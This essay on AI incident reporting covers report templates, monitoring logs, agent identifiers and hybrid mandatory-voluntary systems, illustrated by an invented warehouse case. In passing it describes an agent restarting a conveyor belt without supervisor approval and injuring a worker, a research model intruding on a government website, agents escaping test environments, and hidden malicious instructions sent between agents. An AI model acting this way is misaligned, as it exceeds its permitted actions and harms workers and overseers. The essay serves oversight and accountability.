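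Wei and Heim argue that a reporting system may need reports from many kinds of people when evidence is scattered. They cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife were reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that other people had also filed, so a second report of a known event can still be useful.

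They also cite a European Commission poll on faulty products, in which consumers complained to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% and to a government agency 10%. The company closest to the user of an AI product is often an app maker, so a reporting system that leaves out app makers would probably miss most complaints.

A government could give each group of reporters its own channel, as the FAA does with at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of aviation worker. Or it could offer a single point of contact, like the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of oil spills and railway accidents and passes them to the right agency. A single contact looks better for AI, because a city with a faulty benefits app can't tell whether the problem is in the form, the host or the model.

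The main doubt is whether companies would take part. Aviation's voluntary system has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it, removes reporters' identities and has no power to punish airlines, and the FAA generally can't use the reports for enforcement. When the US rail regulator copied the system, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim think an AI system could also struggle to attract companies, because developers compete fiercely, guard technical details and have almost no unions to help run it. They suggest involving companies early in the design and offering reporters some protection from liability. They also expect voluntary reporting to supplement mandatory reports of severe harm, so low participation would do less damage.

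### A form that several companies could fill in

When several companies report an event, someone has to recognise that their reports describe the same one. In July 2026 Sidhu and colleagues published a reporting template with several fields that would make this easier, though it has no procedure for matching reports from different companies.

| Field | How it would help | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
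| Incident ID | Joins reports directly | Designed to link a first report to its follow-up and final reports |
| Start, detection and end dates | Narrow the search | Each company may notice the event on a different day |
| Model name and version | Rule out events involving other models | A city may not know them, and a reseller may have misstated them |
| Actual use and deployment settings | Show the kind of product and the tools it could use | The developer or host may not know |
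| Interactions with other systems | Can name other companies' products | Two firms may describe the same link differently |
| Affected people and type of harm | Connect an injury to an entry in a log | Often only the deployer knows |
| Reporter's role and contact details | Let an official call and ask | Cloud hosts and resellers have no box of their own, so the role alone may not identify them |

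The body that receives the first report assigns the incident ID, but Sidhu and colleagues don't explain how a second company would learn it. They also appear to require the model's name and version, which could stop the people closest to the harm from completing the form.

It would help if reports also identified the product and the individual request. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template for high-risk systems asks for an EU database number, a serial or batch number and software versions. For the request, the app maker and the host could both keep the same code in their logs. If both companies quoted that code, an official could match their reports without guessing from dates and descriptions.

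A form is useless if nobody has kept the evidence. Sidhu and colleagues therefore propose monitoring guidelines as well, under which companies would:

- monitor a system for as long as it operates, and more closely if it is riskier;
- set and review limits for false alarms and missed incidents;
- log inputs, outputs, model versions and settings, with timed records of updates, fine-tuning and changes to tools;
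- record how many people an incident affected, how badly and for how long;
- collect as little personal data as possible.

The last aim conflicts with detailed logging, and privacy is the best argument against the guidelines. A bank that pays for zero data retention has chosen to have no record of its inputs and outputs. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that logs replace names with codes or combine records into totals where feasible. They concede that attackers can sometimes still recover sensitive information, and that collecting less data can make incidents harder to trace. Companies could compromise by keeping times, version numbers and request codes without the text, which would usually be enough to match two reports but often not to explain what went wrong.

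Sidhu and colleagues describe the guidelines and template as starting points, and neither appears to be in use yet.

### Identifiers for AI agents

Matching would be easier still with an identifier attached before anything goes wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for each agent instance, meaning one running copy of an agent with its own user, history and tools, and compares it to an aircraft's tail number. The identifier could lead to information such as the person or company responsible for the agent. A trusted intermediary could keep that name private and release it after an incident, much as an internet provider can identify a customer for a criminal investigation.

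The identifier is meant for agents that act in several places. If one agent damages records at three companies, each company sees what looks like a different visitor. Login tokens and internet addresses don't reliably link the visits, because a token works for only one service and several users may share an address. The identifier would show that all three visitors were the same agent. It could also link an agent to the sub-agents it creates, which matters if the agent splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces.

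Chan and colleagues also want agents to file incident reports, alongside people. Suppose one company's agent sends another company's agent a message containing hidden malicious instructions. The first company can't see what happens next, but the second agent could report the message. Such reports would be especially useful with downloaded models, because no developer or host can monitor an agent that runs on someone's own computer.

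In the Medicare case, if OpenAI's research model had presented an identifier when it entered the Australian website, Services Australia might have traced the model to OpenAI as soon as it noticed the intrusion, instead of waiting for OpenAI to call.

But the agents that most need identifying are the least likely to carry an identifier. Someone who stole an agent would remove its identifier, and an agent that had escaped its test environment might never have received one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that identifiers can be stolen, can help attackers choose targets, and are useful only if many websites recognise them. They suggest that websites could require identifiers, perhaps through a separate entrance for agents. That works for a site that deals only with agents, but a site that also serves ordinary software may be unable to tell which visitors should have an identifier.

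If agents can file reports, an attacker could generate thousands of convincing false ones to distract officials from a real incident. Chan and colleagues suggest tying each report to a verified person or company, which would slow such an attack but also exclude some people who need anonymity.

These ideas remain proposals, although parts of them would build on login and identity systems that companies already use.

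### Mandatory, voluntary and public reports together

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, argue that no single kind of reporting is enough. They wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Under their proposal, the law would require certain companies to report certain incidents. Companies and professionals could voluntarily report others, and the public and journalists could report what they had seen. A central authority would set minimum requirements for every agency's forms, and an independent board would investigate the most serious cases.

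Their evidence for mandatory reporting comes partly from hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system collected 176 from the state over a similar period. Some of that gap may exist because the voluntary system covered only events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. Even so, a difference of more than sixty to one suggests that voluntary reporting missed many events.

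Public reporting can reveal incidents that the law doesn't cover. By September 2023 the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports submitted by the public, had linked 2,813 reports to 547 incidents, or about five per incident. Its editors had in effect given all the reports of an event a shared number, but published articles are much easier to compare than confidential company logs.

Of the countries Dixon and Frase surveyed, only China had AI rules that required incident reports at the time. The EU and three US states have since made reporting mandatory, and the states' channels also accept reports from the public. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists further sources of information in the EU: protected whistleblowers, complaints from citizens, and complaints about developers from companies that build on their models. Much of the hybrid reporting system therefore exists in law, though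 mostly for severe harm.

The investigation board that Dixon and Frase proposed does not appear to exist yet. CSET published a follow-up in January 2025 with a standard list of facts for reports, and the Federation of American Scientists has proposed a federal reporting hub, probably at NIST. Neither has become a national system. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that EU law requires providers of AI systems to investigate serious incidents but does not specifically require them to report the results.

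A reporting law may also produce few reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges countries partly by whether official records show that authorities have received or handled specific AI incidents. California's first yearly summary is due in January 2027, so outsiders can't yet judge its system that way. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), voluntary initiatives still do most of the reporting. The paper suggests that governments should support independent databases, which could be used to check companies' reports against other evidence.

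The hybrid's weakness is that its voluntary and mandatory parts have conflicting purposes. Companies report candidly when they expect no punishment, while mandatory reports often lead to penalties. Wei and Heim found that a single reporting system rarely achieves both learning and accountability, and they suggest running separate systems. In Illinois, developers' reports go to the Attorney General as well as the emergency agency, so a developer has little reason to volunteer a borderline case. A separate office without enforcement powers could take voluntary reports, as NASA does for aviation, as long as it could still match them with the mandatory ones.

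### One injury and three companies

The invented warehouse agent shows how these ideas would fit together. The agent used an old maintenance command to restart a conveyor belt without a supervisor's approval, and the belt broke a worker's hand. Suppose that three companies each hold part of the explanation:

- The warehouse knows when the belt restarted, who was hurt and that no supervisor had approved it.
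- The app maker's logs show that the agent was behind on its deliveries and went looking for another way to restart the belt.
- The developer released a new version of the model nine days earlier. Its tests had shown that the new version takes more shortcuts when a task is late.

Today, the app maker might delete the old command and consider the problem solved. The developer, which supplies the model through a cloud host, might never hear of the injury. Meanwhile, another firm's agent could be using the same version of the model to open and close loading-bay doors.

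With a shared event number, a duty to pass reports along and protection for good-faith reporters, the case could go like this:

1. The warehouse sends a short report to a public office, which assigns the number 417. The warehouse leaves the model's name blank because it doesn't know it.
2. The warehouse sends the number and the time of the injury to the app maker.
3. The app maker files its own report under 417, with the agent's identifier, the model version and the sequence of commands. It sends the number and a summary to the cloud host and the developer.
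4. The developer adds the release date and the test results.
5. The office reads the three reports together and counts one injury.
6. The developer drafts a warning, and the host sends it to every customer using that version. App makers pass it to the warehouses and other businesses they serve.

Each part depends on the others. Without the duty, the warehouse might never share the number. The office needs the number because it could otherwise count three reports received weeks apart as three incidents, or fail to connect the test results with the injury. The host matters in the last step because it knows which of its customers use the new version, and the developer may not.

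Protection matters most when the app maker files its report, because its logs show that it left a dangerous command in place and the developer could suspend its account. The law could bar developers from suspending a customer merely for reporting, while still letting them switch off a dangerous agent. Deliberately false reports would not be protected.

None of this would prove that the update caused the injury, because the old version might have found the same command. An investigator would need to run both versions on the app maker's logged requests and compare the results, which is a good reason to keep the logs.

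No company or government seems to have tried this full arrangement for AI incidents.

### Too many reports, and other costs

Reports of near misses could overwhelm any office that tried to read them all. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from healthcare that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm. But if lawmakers limit the reports with narrow or vague definitions, companies can exploit them. When some US states exempted encrypted data from breach reporting, companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

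Filtering reports at each level would be better. In nuclear power and pesticides, local or national bodies handle ordinary cases and pass on those with wider lessons. An app maker could likewise count corrected mistakes and report only injuries and unusual patterns. Duplicate reports would be easier to handle if they carried the same event number.

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle, since the developer in the warehouse case would have to disclose unpublished test results. It could send them to the public office alone, while the app maker received only a warning. FAS proposes a similar limit that would let only government agencies see sensitive details of AI systems. Dixon and Frase acknowledge the concern about proprietary data but mostly leave the solution to others. A legal duty would also override the confidentiality clauses in developers' contracts, which a voluntary scheme would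 not. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a recommendation by The Future Society, a non-profit, for a statutory right of access to incident data.

Fear of lawsuits discourages reporting in other fields. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians were more likely to report an incident if courts could not obtain the report. Complete secrecy would be unfair to the injured worker, who may need evidence to claim compensation. A compromise would keep the report out of court but leave the underlying logs available. The law would also have to require companies to keep those logs because, as Wei and Heim warn, firms worried about litigation may deliberately record less.

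The burden on small firms depends largely on how many forms they have to complete. Wei and Heim report that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents, some of them duplicates. A five-person app maker would struggle with a similar arrangement for AI. Sidhu and colleagues would limit the first report to facts the reporter can reasonably provide, let the reporter mark many answers as estimated or unknown, and leave technical analysis until later. That should make one report manageable, but preserving logs and answering investigators' questions could cost much more. Wei and Heim did not do a full cost-benefit analysis, so their work doesn't show whether the benefits justify the cost for a firm that size.
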